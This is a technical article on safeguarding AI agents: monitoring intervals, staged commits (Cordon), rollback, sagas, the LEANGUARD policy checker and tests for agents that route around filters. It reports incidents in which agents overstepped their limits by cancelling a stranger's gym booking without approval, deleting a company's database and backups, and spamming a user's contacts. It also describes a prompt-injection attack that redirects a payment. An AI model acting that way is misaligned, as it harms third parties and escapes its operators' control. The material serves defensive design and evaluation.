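Holding effects back until a check passes avoids these problems, but someone has to wait. Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, holds an agent's changes and messages until it can check the whole task. On 45 workflows that contained a risky step, average task time was 24.6 to 27.9 percent lower with Cordon than without it. This doesn't show that checking saves time, because the agents also did less work with the model, using 23.6 to 28.4 percent fewer tokens, and the comparison excludes the time spent waiting for approval.

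Waiting for a person's approval can easily be the longest delay. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, each needing a 53-millisecond check, and two of them also need a person's approval. The automatic checks take about two seconds. If the person answers each request after five minutes, the approvals take ten minutes. A test that automates the person's answers or leaves out the waiting time will miss nearly all of the delay.

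Cordon lets the agent keep working while its changes await a check, because the agent can read its own pending changes as if they had taken effect. Everyone else still sees the old state. If the agent makes a mistake in step 10 and the check comes after step 200, it may have to redo the next 190 steps. Checking every step avoids that, but a judge that takes 1.57 seconds per check would add more than five minutes over 200 steps.

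### How often to check

A monitor that reads the state after an agent's actions take effect has to run repeatedly, and its operators have to choose how often. Suppose each check costs c, and harmful episodes begin at random, on average λ per hour. Each episode does damage at a rate of D per hour until the next check finds and stops it.

With a check every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. An episode is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it lasts T/2 on average and does DT/2 of damage. The total hourly cost is

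c/T + λDT/2

The derivative with respect to T is −c/T² + λD/2. Setting this to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/λD)

With c = $0.50, λ = 0.01 per hour and D = $400 per hour, T is half an hour:

| Interval | Checks, per hour | Expected damage, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $5.00 | $0.20 | $5.20 |
| 15 minutes | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 30 minutes | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
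| 1 hour | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 4 hours | $0.13 | $8.00 | $8.13 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the cost by only 25 percent, which helps because operators rarely know λ well. If episodes were four times as frequent as assumed, the best interval would be 15 minutes, and operators who kept checking every 30 minutes would pay $5 an hour instead of $4.

If an observation delay keeps damage from becoming visible until d hours after it begins, each episode lasts d hours longer, which adds λDd to the hourly cost. A one-hour delay raises the total in the example from $2 to $6. The added term doesn't depend on T, so the best interval is still half an hour, and checking more often won't reduce the extra $4. Computing time has the same effect, but 20 seconds of it adds only about two cents an hour.

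A check may also miss visible damage. If each check finds a continuing episode with probability q, independently of earlier checks, an episode lasts T(1/q − 1/2) on average. With q = .5, episodes last three times as long as with a perfect check. The best interval then falls to about 17 minutes, and the cost rises to $3.46 an hour. If the check can't read the affected state, q is zero and checking more often doesn't help.

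### When one act does all the damage

The formula assumes that damage keeps growing until somebody stops it. The damage from an agent that sends customers wrong prices may grow this way, but the damage from one that deletes a database doesn't.

Suppose a deletion takes ten seconds and causes a loss of $4,000. The damage rate is then $400 per second, and the formula gives a check every 30 seconds. These checks would cost $60 an hour but reduce the expected loss by less than $7 an hour, from $40 to about $33, because two thirds of the deletions would still finish before the next check.

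The mistake is to treat the loss as if it could grow without limit. Let L be the total loss and m the time it takes to occur, and assume that the checks are more than m apart. A check can then reduce the loss only if an episode began within the last m hours, which has a probability of about λm. On average, it arrives when half the damage has happened, so the expected saving per check is

λmL/2

For the ten-second deletion, each check saves about 6 cents on average, well below the 50 cents it costs. If the same $4,000 loss built up over ten hours, each check would save $200 on average. When the damage is instantaneous, m is zero and a later check saves nothing, unless the operators can restore what the agent destroyed.

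To prevent such a loss, the check has to decide before the deletion commits. Suppose the shop holds all the agent's changes and releases them at the next check. If the agent makes n changes an hour and each costs the shop w for every hour it waits, the hourly cost is

c/T + nwT/2

This is the earlier formula with nw in place of λD. With eight changes an hour, each costing 50 cents for every hour it waits, nw is $4, so the best interval is again half an hour and the total cost is $2 an hour. That is far less than the expected loss of $40, provided the shop can hold every change that could do such damage and the check detects the deletion among them.

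## Holding back, undoing and compensating for effects

An outcome check that reads actual results, instead of predicting them, can't decide until the results exist somewhere. To prevent harm as well as detect it, the system must be able to discard the effects before releasing them or undo them afterward. For example, a shop could hold its agent's changes until the next check, or keep a snapshot to restore if an hourly monitor detects harm.

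### When an effect is reversible

An effect is *reversible* if the operators can reach the earlier state again, at acceptable cost, before anyone relies on the change. Let d be the time from the effect to its detection, r the time it takes to restore the earlier state, and t the time until some person or program first relies on the change. The last part of the definition then requires

d + r < t

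Suppose the shop's agent halves a product's price by mistake, a monitor finds the error after 30 minutes, and an employee corrects it within another minute. If this happens at three in the morning, five hours before the next order, correcting the price fully reverses the error. If it happens at noon, when an order comes in every ten minutes, about three customers will have bought at the wrong price before the correction. The database edit is just as easy to reverse at noon, but the shop also has to honour or cancel those sales.

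Restoring the "earlier state" means restoring only what the effect changed. If the agent deletes a customer record at 11:00 and the operators restore the whole database to 10:59, they get the record back but lose every order that arrived after 10:59. Exact rollback is much simpler when nobody else can see or change the data until it is done, and staging is designed to provide that isolation.

### How Cordon stages a task

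Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, borrows the idea of a *transaction* from databases, where it means a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A Cordon transaction covers a whole delegated task, including retries and any intermediate files. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Cordon carries out local changes, such as file edits and deletions, in a shadow copy.
2. It puts outgoing messages and requests to outside services in a queue, along with their destinations and any approval they need.
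3. It records dependencies. Every tool result gets an identifier, and when the agent uses that result in a summary, a file or a message, Cordon links the two.
4. It checks the copy, the queue, the links and the agent's permissions together.
5. If the check passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the queue. Otherwise it discards both.

Let W and D be the local writes and deletions in transaction T, E its outgoing effects, and Cₜ the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t. The rule for committing is

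commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

A transaction may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, its outgoing effects are still in the queue, and Cordon can still restore the local files.

In the shop, the agent might delete 40,000 customer records in the copy and then queue an email telling staff that the disk has space again. If the check rejects the deletions, Cordon discards the email too, so nobody receives a report of work that never took effect. A filter that checked only the email would have had no basis for blocking it.

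The dependency links record history that a test of the final state lacks. One of Cordon's nine invariants forbids any chain of links from secret material to an unauthorized destination, even if what would arrive there is a summary that never repeats the secret. Another forbids untrusted input from justifying a change to sensitive files unless the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy allow it. A third limits each human approval to one action, one destination and one period of time.

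To run a command, Cordon copies the working folder, adds the task's pending changes to the copy and runs the command there, by default without network access. Startup time grows with the size of the folder.

### A crash halfway through

Local files and outside services can't change together in a single step, so a crash may leave a task half committed. Cordon writes a list of the staged changes and queued effects before it commits. After a restart, it compares this list with the files and either finishes the commit or rolls back. If the crash interrupted a command and left a partial record, Cordon can't determine how far the command got, so it refers the case to a person.

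Outgoing requests are harder. If the machine crashes after Cordon sends a payment request but before a reply arrives, the payment may or may not have gone through. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, and dropping it could leave the supplier unpaid. Cordon gives each request an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognize a repeat and carry out the request only once. Cordon resends a request only if it has evidence that doing so is safe. Otherwise, it records the information it has so that somebody can investigate or compensate.

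### What the Cordon tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. The risks were writing to sensitive files, writing to them through a command, sending out a secret read earlier, uploading something derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once. The plain agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on the existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the effect was committed. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect was committed.

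In one workflow, which resembles the storage task, a clean-up command deletes many files inside a folder where the agent has permission to work, so a sandbox allows it. Cordon runs the command in the copy, counts the deletions and discards them because there are more than its policy permits. The same rule would allow a smaller deletion that removed only the important files.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves, and Cordon's invariants also define what counts as a violation in them. The result shows that Cordon can collect the evidence its rules require and apply the rules in time. It doesn't show whether those rules cover the harms that occur in a working business. The total of 14 is also the sum across nine defences, each tested on five workflows, so a system that combined several of them might have stopped more.

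Staging didn't noticeably disrupt ordinary work. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, the agent's success rate rose from 87.5 to 90.0 percent on τ-bench and stayed at 100 percent on Terminal-Bench. Chen and colleagues regard this as no real change. Neither test measures how often Cordon blocks permitted work that looks like a violation.

To measure rollback, they scripted five failures, let each one happen, undid it and tested whether the work could resume. They compared Cordon with three ways of restoring files in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code:

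| Method | Median rollback | Median full recovery | Median differences left over | Work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The 4.17 milliseconds cover only the rollback operation. Full recovery also includes the failed step and a check that work can resume. Cordon was slower than Git at full recovery because it prepares more before anything goes wrong. Git's first two methods left behind files that Git doesn't track. The third removed most of those files but failed in the scenario where the agent had changed file permissions. Operators who plan to rely on a rollback should check what it doesn't undo.

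Cordon's time savings exclude the wait for approval. Including it, the average task took 31.35 seconds when every request was approved, 22.7 percent longer than the plain agent's 25.55 seconds. Refusing every risky transaction cut the average to 23.64 seconds because it ended some tasks early. The two sets of figures imply a wait of only 12 or 13 seconds per approved task, and few people would answer that quickly throughout a working day.

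### Checkpoints and retries

A simpler design lets the agent change the real files but keeps a copy to restore. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025), the system runs safe commands directly, refuses destructive ones, and copies the workspace before running any others. When a program ends, it returns a number called an *exit code*, and zero conventionally means success. If a command run after copying returns any other code, the system restores the copy.

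An exit code shows whether a program ran without error, not whether anyone wanted the result. A command that successfully deletes the customer records returns zero, and the system then discards the copy that could have restored them. In Yan's tests, all 20 failures that should have triggered a rollback did, but a harmful command that works as written doesn't count as a failure. Software could check the actual outcome by comparing the saved copy with the current records before discarding it.

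The copying is slow. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds with a checkpoint of a 250-megabyte workspace. Yan calls this an overhead of 14.5 percent, but the increase between those two times is about 39 percent. If copying time grew in proportion to size, checkpointing a 25-gigabyte workspace would add about three minutes to every such command. Some file systems can take snapshots without copying everything, and Yan suggests using one of them in later versions.

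When an agent works on the real files, other programs can read its changes before the system reverses them. Restoring the files from an earlier copy also overwrites anything a colleague has saved since.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a system that divides a data-analysis agent's long task into smaller units and checks each one, instead of checking once at the end. In each unit, the agent explores the files, runs code and validates the result. A unit that passes becomes part of the saved work. If a unit fails, the system discards its files, keeps the failed steps out of the agent's memory, and lets the agent try again up to twice with feedback on what went wrong.

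The validation combines error messages, a review by a language model and a measure of confidence. For a piece of code with n tokens, to which a small model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the confidence is

exp((1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ)

The system calculates this once with the evidence from the exploration and once without it. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may not be based on it, so the agent tries again. This tests whether the data support an analysis, but a well-supported analysis could still lead to a harmful change.

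Sun and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks:

| Model | Score, Claude Code → new agent | Code steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 64.0 → 74.6 | 9.4 → 22.8 | $0.08 → $0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2 → 77.4 | 8.8 → 22.5 | $0.12 → $0.61 |

Discarding failed attempts accounted for part of the gain. In one of the benchmark's six domains, letting failed steps change the files and the agent's memory lowered the score from 90.0 to 78.3. This is a reason to stage work even where nothing dangerous can happen. But the scores are based on answers, so they don't show whether the design limits harm. The overhead comes from extra exploration and retries as well as rollback.

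### Compensation and sagas

Staging doesn't work when a task needs an outside response before it can continue. An agent that must book a hotel near whichever conference venue accepts its request can't hold that request until the end. It has to commit part of the work early and have a plan for what to do if a later part fails.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described such a plan for databases in 1987 and called it a *saga*. A saga splits a long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits separately, and gives each step that may need reversing a compensating step Cᵢ. If every step succeeds, the job is done. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so the full sequence is

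T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

To fill an order, a shop's agent might reserve the product, charge the customer's card and book a courier. If no courier will deliver to the address, the agent refunds the card and then releases the product. This nearly restores the starting point, but the customer's statement shows a charge and a refund, and another shopper may have seen the product listed as sold out and bought it elsewhere.

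In Yan's cloud computing example, an agent rents a server and then fails a check. Restoring the local files leaves the server running, and the provider keeps charging for it until the software sends a second request to shut it down. Yan concludes that a sandbox that permits calls to outside services needs a defined inverse for each call.

Compensations can fail too. If three compensations each have an independent 98 percent chance of success, all three succeed in about 94 percent of cases. Developers therefore try to write compensations that the system can safely repeat until they work.

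The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a job consists of an email, which can't be unsent, and two other steps that each fail independently 10 percent of the time. If the shop sends the email first, 19 percent of its emails (1 − 0.9²) will be about jobs that later fail. Sending the email last avoids this. Cordon's queue puts outgoing effects last by default, but in a saga the developer has to choose the order.

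### Messages, secrets and payments

The sender of a message can apologize for it but can't undo its effect on someone who has already read it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, access to his iMessage account. Boyd says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. If the messages had first gone into a queue with a limit of 20 an hour, most of them would still have been unsent when he noticed.

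Operators can't undo the disclosure of a secret by deleting the message that contained it. If the secret is a password or an access key, they can replace it so that the old one stops working, but they can't replace a customer's medical history. Replacing a key limits further damage but doesn't reverse anything an outsider has already done with it.

A payment can be refunded, but a refund is a second payment that may involve a fee and usually depends on the recipient or a bank. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, that supplier may dispute the error or have already spent the money. Even a full refund a week later doesn't undo the harm to a shop that couldn't pay its rent while the money was gone.

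### The gym waiting list

An incident in Australia shows that an agent can easily cause an effect it cannot reverse. According to ASD (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ABC News reported on August 10 that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user, Andrew, had asked the assistant whether it could move him up the list for a class. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, and says the removal "reportedly" happened. The published accounts are based on what Andrew said and the messages the agent sent him.

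Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes those messages. The agent told Andrew it had tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations by trying to cancel the first person's on the list. The cancellation had gone through, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to put the person back, it answered, "I have no way to restore them." The person would have to rejoin the list.

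According to PhoneArena, the booking system checked who was making a reservation or joining a waiting list, but not who was cancelling. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the list but couldn't act for that stranger to reverse the removal. The gym's staff may have been able to, since whether an action can be reversed depends on who has the authority to reverse it. Rejoining the list would only compensate for the removal unless someone also restored the person's place at the front.

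This is a problem for software that relies on a list of inverse calls. "Join the waiting list" looks like the inverse of "cancel", and a trial with Andrew's own booking would probably have confirmed it. The inverse failed only because the booking belonged to someone else. A developer would have to test the pair of calls with the same permissions and kind of target as in real use.

The agent also described the cancellation as a test, but it ran the test on the live system, where the cancellation took effect immediately. Although Andrew had no copy of the gym's system to experiment on, his own software could have held the request in a queue and checked whether the reservation was his. That check would have had to run before the request left his computer, because neither he nor the agent could reverse the cancellation afterwards.

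### Delayed deletion

A service that stores data can make deletion reversible for a while. It hides the deleted data from users but erases them only after a grace period of length g. Operators can get the data back as long as

g > d + r

where d is again the time to detection and r the time to restore. With a grace period of seven days, a weekly check would be too late for a deletion made just after the previous check, because restoring the data also takes time. A daily check would leave several days to spare.

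Delayed deletion conflicts with the storage agent's task, because data in a grace period still take up space. The agent deletes the customer records, measures the disk and finds it as full as before. An obvious next step is to empty the recycle bin or shorten the grace period, which the retention setting in the shop's hosting account allows. Delayed deletion protects the records only if the agent can't change the delay. The operators could restrict that setting to an account the agent can't access, and tell the agent to count data in the grace period as space that will become free later.

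### Backups that the agent can reach

Like a grace period, a backup makes it possible to recover data that an agent has deleted, but it also covers data that the agent has altered. It works only if the agent can't destroy the backup along with the original.

PocketOS, a car-rental software company, lost its production database and its backups in a single call. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, drawing on founder Jer Crane's account, says the backups were stored at the level of the database's storage volume. The company's customers had to reconstruct months of booking records by hand. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

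The deletion wasn't reversible by the definition above, even where people could rebuild the records. Car-rental companies use their bookings every day, so a 30-hour interruption affected customers before it ended. Businesses that had never used the agent also bore the burden of the manual work.

The number of backups mattered less here than who could delete them. Suppose the original and a backup each have a 1 in 100 chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If every loss comes from the misuse of a single credential that can delete both, the chance is still 1 in 100, the same as with no backup, and adding more backups under that credential doesn't lower it. The backup needs a separate credential, stored where the agent can't find it. Some storage services also block the deletion of backups before a fixed date, even by the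 account's owner.

Even with a protected backup, the shop loses any changes made since the backup when it restores the database. If it makes a backup every night, it loses 12 hours of changes on average, or 96 orders at eight orders an hour. The operators can avoid most of this loss by copying only the missing customer records from the backup into the live database. The comparison used by the outcome check can produce a list of those records.

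Backups can expire before anyone notices slow damage. Suppose the agent empties a few old records each day and the shop keeps every nightly backup for 30 days. If nobody notices for two months, the oldest remaining backup was made after a month of damage, so the contents of the records emptied in that month are gone. The condition for delayed deletion applies here too, with g as the time the shop keeps a backup. Keeping one backup a month for a year would extend g to a year and add only 12 copies.

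## Dividing the work between action filters and outcome checks

A protected backup lets the shop recover deleted records, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent. Operators therefore have to choose safeguards separately for each effect they want to prevent.

### The case for each

Advocates of action filters emphasize that some effects can't be reversed. Errico argues that a control has to decide before an action runs, because an agent can complete a multi-step attack within seconds and much of the damage is permanent. A tool call is also a practical place to decide, because it is a structured request that software can inspect, even after developers replace the model behind it. If the filter is ordinary code, the same input always gets the same answer, so an auditor can trace every refusal to a rule. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) adds that later checks can miss damage, since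 a test passes if it doesn't cover the part of a file that an edit damaged. A filter can instead refuse any action it can't verify.

Filters work especially well at a step that the agent has to take anyway. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a rule that refused every call that would change data until the agent had completed a verification step. None of 467 such calls ran before verification, compared with 4.3 percent without the rule. The agent succeeded about as often with the rule (.490) as without it (.462).

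Advocates of outcome checks argue that action filters can miss routes nobody listed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a mechanism that judges each action separately can't verify actions the agent hasn't generated yet. Chen and colleagues' Cordon judges the whole task while its changes are still staged. Operators describe the results they won't accept, and a new tool or an unusual sequence of calls needs no new rule if its effects appear in the copy or the queue. A staged check also runs early enough to stop irreversible effects, so Errico's argument applies only to checks that run after the commit. The objection about incomplete tests still applies to staged checks.

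### Three questions about an unwanted effect

Operators can choose an arrangement by answering three questions about one effect at a time:

1. Is there a chokepoint that software can block without stopping much permitted work?
2. Can a check see the effect before it commits?
3. Can the operators undo the effect before anybody relies on it?

| Chokepoint? | Visible before commit? | Undoable in time? | Arrangement |
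|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes or no | A filter at the chokepoint |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | An outcome check on staged changes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Either one, or both if a single miss would be very costly |
| No | No | Yes | A monitor that checks afterwards, with a tested way to restore |
| No | No | No | No access to the capability, or a person's approval |

In the first three rows, the last answer affects how many misses the operators can accept. If they can undo the effect, they can add a monitor and a backup to deal with the misses. Otherwise they need a lower miss rate and will probably have to accept more false blocks.

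The shop needs different arrangements for different parts of the same job. Its agent can remove customer records in several ways, but the database allows staging, so a staged check with a protected backup is a good choice. The hosting company doesn't let customers stage a change to the retention setting, but a filter can refuse the change if only one kind of request can make it. Outgoing email may justify both a filter and a check, because nobody can unsend it and it passes through a single queue where a check can read it.

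The third question is easy to answer too optimistically. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating action needs its own permissions, can fail, and may not reverse every consequence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. It proposes that a rule permitting an action with side effects should also specify the compensation. Whoever writes the rule would then have to find out in advance whether one exists. *Atomix* (2026) uses different commit rules for different classes of effect, because compensation can't recall an email once it is sent.

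The answer to all three questions might be no for an agent that operates the hosting company's website through a browser. Many pages can erase data, the company offers no trial copy, and erased data can't be recovered. In that case, the operators can give the agent a read-only account or no account at all.

Asking for a person's approval is less restrictive, but without a chokepoint, software that can't recognize every action that erases data can't ask a person about each one. The person has to approve something broader that every route requires, such as each login to the website. Approval also works badly for frequent actions. Errico warns that agents make hundreds of calls a minute and that overloaded reviewers start approving requests without examining them. Attackers can also forge approval prompts, so that the person sees a description of one action and approves another.

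### LEANGUARD

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) combines features of action filters and outcome checks. It intercepts a tool call before the call runs, but checks the change the call would make against trusted records of the system's state. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent is handling an exchange for a shop's customer. An attacker has planted an instruction in a tool's output, and the agent tries to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD deals with this in five steps:

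1. The agent proposes an ordinary tool call, and the software that runs LEANGUARD holds it.
2. An adapter takes a snapshot of the database and works out the facts that the policy needs, such as which cards belong to the account. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so the planted instruction can't establish that the customer agreed.
3. LEANGUARD applies its rules to these facts and to a journal of earlier events. It refuses the charge because the card isn't on the account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.
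4. The agent receives the rules it broke and a hint. It asks the customer and submits a corrected call.
5. LEANGUARD allows the corrected call and records it before the tool runs. A single-use operation therefore can't run twice, even if the first reply never arrives.

LEANGUARD allows a call if and only if

at least one permit applies ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition applies ∧ every rule evaluates without error

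The first condition makes the policy an allow list, so the storage agent couldn't change the retention setting unless somebody had written a permit for it. The last condition makes LEANGUARD block a call when the data it needs are missing.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer service tasks from τ²-bench. Without LEANGUARD, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LEANGUARD they made none, but this follows from the design, because the same Lean policy defines violations and decides which calls run.

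| | No guard | Refusals without reasons | Refusals with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a judging model flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The judging model applied the benchmark's full written policy, including parts the Lean rules leave out. An audit of the runs it flagged in the last column found mistakes by the judge, requirements missing from the Lean policy, and some faulty records of customers' consent. The drop in completed tasks could be due to chance when refusals gave reasons (p = .21), but probably not when they didn't (p = .007).

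LEANGUARD was also tested on DTap, a benchmark that attacks agents with malicious instructions. It reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and of attacks hidden in data from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, because LEANGUARD had permission only to read data in these tests and so blocked ordinary bookings and trades along with the attacks. The drop shows how much withholding a capability can reduce the number of harmless tasks an agent completes. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes to data, success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75 percent while the success of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

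Across DTap, 289 attacks still succeeded, but none of them involved a data-changing call that LEANGUARD had allowed. The harm was in the text of the agent's reply, such as a misstated bill or a manipulated diagnosis.

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every history, LEANGUARD allows a call only when the facts and the journal satisfy the policy's formal meaning. This rules out programming errors that would let the software allow what the policy forbids.

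The proof doesn't show that the policy is right. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies and people corrected them, so any requirement they overlooked is missing from the proof. The guarantee assumes that the adapter reports the database accurately and that every consequential tool call passes through LEANGUARD. It doesn't cover the software that turns a conversation into a record of consent.

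The proof also concerns a decision made before the tool runs. If a database trigger adds an unapproved row, as in the invoice example, LEANGUARD won't catch it unless somebody has included the trigger in the rules. A staged check could read the extra row. LEANGUARD is therefore still an action filter, but it has far more information than the request alone provides.

Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. Of 252 refusals caused by the values in a call, the search found a permitted alternative for 88, usually a refund to the original payment method. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds and proved that the policy allowed each alternative. An agent that received such an alternative might have less reason to look for another route, but the search ran only after the agents had finished, so no agent received one.

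### The kernel as a backstop

LEANGUARD's guarantee fails if an agent can act without making a tool call that LEANGUARD sees. AARM, Errico's specification for runtime controls, addresses this problem by layering them. A control in the operating system's kernel is the hardest to bypass, but it can't detect that an agent told to summarize sales for company leadership is sending customer data to an outsider.

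A kernel control alone therefore can't satisfy AARM, which requires some decisions to take into account the user's request and the agent's earlier actions. Errico recommends that a gateway, or code inside the agent's software, make those decisions. The kernel then enforces a short list of absolute bans, such as those on known malicious addresses and sensitive files, in case an action gets past the first layer.

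The shop could use this arrangement to create a chokepoint. A kernel rule could stop the agent's programs from contacting the hosting company directly, leaving the gateway as the only route. The gateway could then read each request, so the kernel wouldn't need to. Toyoda and colleagues tested a similar combination, with a network block instead of a kernel rule, and the block prevented both direct connections in their test.

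Errico's comparison of the layers is based on reasoning, not measurement. An installed kernel control may also cover less than it could from that position, as ActPlane did in tests by Toyoda and colleagues. If the agent runs on another company's servers, the shop can't access the kernel. Errico suggests that the shop then check requests at the tools it provides, which protects only those tools.

### Losses and refusals in 1,000 tasks

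Suppose the shop gives its agent 1,000 clean-up tasks, and in 20 of them the agent's first plan would lose customer records. An action filter stops 90 percent of these plans, so 2 get through. In half of the 18 blocked tasks, the agent finds another route that also loses records. That adds 9 losses, for a total of 11.

A staged outcome check that catches 95 percent of losses, whatever the route, leaves 1 loss. If the shop uses both the filter and the check, the check examines the 11 losses that get past the filter. It misses 5 percent of those, or 0.55, provided its misses are independent of the filter's.

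The other 980 tasks are harmless. The filter wrongly refuses 1 percent of them and the check 3 percent. If these errors are independent too, the two together refuse 980 × (1 − .99 × .97), or about 38.9 of them.

| | Tasks that lose records | Permitted tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 0 |
| Filter only | 11 | 9.8 |
| Check only | 1 | 29.4 |
| Both | 0.55 | 38.9 |

If a shop has only the filter, adding the check prevents 10.45 more losses but causes 29.1 more refusals, or about 3 for each loss prevented. If it has only the check, adding the filter prevents just 0.45 more losses and causes 9.5 more refusals, or about 21 for each loss prevented. In that case, the filter is worth adding only if a loss is more than 21 times as bad as a refused task. Losing a customer's only records may well be that bad, but losing files that the shop can restore in a minute probably isn't.

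These figures assume that agents give up when the check rejects their work. If half of them tried again after each rejection, and the check missed 5 percent of the new attempts, the check alone would leave about 1.9 losses instead of 1.

Shared blind spots also change the result. Suppose the one loss that the check misses involves the scanned contracts, and the filter's author forgot about them too. Both mechanisms miss that loss, so total losses are 1 instead of 0.55, and the filter has added refusals without preventing any losses. If the filter does stop that loss and the agent gives up, total losses are zero. Ray gives general bounds for a gate that blocks whenever any of its judges objects. With the error rates in this example, the bounds are 0 to 1 losses and 29.4 to 39.2 refusals.

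Those bounds take each mechanism's error rates as fixed, but a filter can change what reaches the check. Suppose all 20 first plans are direct deletions, of which the check catches 95 percent, but it catches only 70 percent of losses by other routes because some appear after it has run. The check alone still leaves 1 loss. With the filter in place, 2 direct deletions and 9 losses by other routes reach the check, and the expected number it misses is

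2 × .05 + 9 × .30 = 2.8

Adding the filter nearly triples the losses because it pushes agents from a route the check covers well to routes it covers badly.

### Testing for routing around

To find out whether this happens, operators can run the same tasks with and without the filter, starting each run from the same state in a copy of their systems. The agent must be able to continue after the filter blocks an action. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends a run as soon as the guard blocks an action. This kind of test can measure whether a guard recognizes harmful calls, but in the shop's example it would count 2 losses instead of 11.

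For each run, the operators should record any refusals, whether a harmful outcome occurred, and whether the agent completed the task. If they counted only refusals, the filter in the example would appear to have prevented 18 losses, when it prevented 9. They should judge harm from the final state, using evidence that doesn't come from the mechanism under test. The outcome check that left out the scanned contracts, for example, would miss those losses in the test too. The operators also have to wait long enough for delayed effects, such as a queued purge, to appear.

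If harm occurs after the filter refuses an action, the agent has probably routed around the limit, so the operators should read those runs. It helps to include both tasks that the agent can finish in a permitted way and tasks that it can't, because an agent may accept a refusal only when it has an easy alternative.

Sankar and colleagues tested three groups of agents on τ²-bench, with no guard, refusals without reasons, and refusals with reasons. Comparing these groups also separates the effect of a refusal from the effect of explaining it. Agents repeated the same call after 30 percent of refusals without reasons and 22 percent of those with reasons.

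Another group of runs without the filter shows how often outcomes change by chance, as they did in Ray's reruns. Sankar and colleagues had a similar problem with their largest model, which solved 43 tasks in the group with unexplained refusals but failed them in the group with explained ones. In 35 of those tasks, the agent that would have received explanations was never refused, so the explanations can't have caused the difference.

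Ray proposes that published tests of such safeguards state whether the agent can see that the safeguard has blocked it, and give the target rates of misses and false blocks. They should also describe the safeguard's rules and the information it relies on.

Measuring whether a filter reduces rare harms requires a large test. If the shop ran 1,000 tasks without the filter and a separate 1,000 with it, and found 20 losses without it and 11 with it, the difference could still be due to chance (p ≈ .1). Running the same tasks both ways and comparing each pair would help if the agent behaved consistently. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 loss per 1,000 tasks from a rate of 0.55, the shop would need about 60,000 tasks in each group. It could learn more from fewer runs by choosing tasks in which the agent's first plan is likely to be harmful, but it wouldn't learn how often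 such plans occur in ordinary work.
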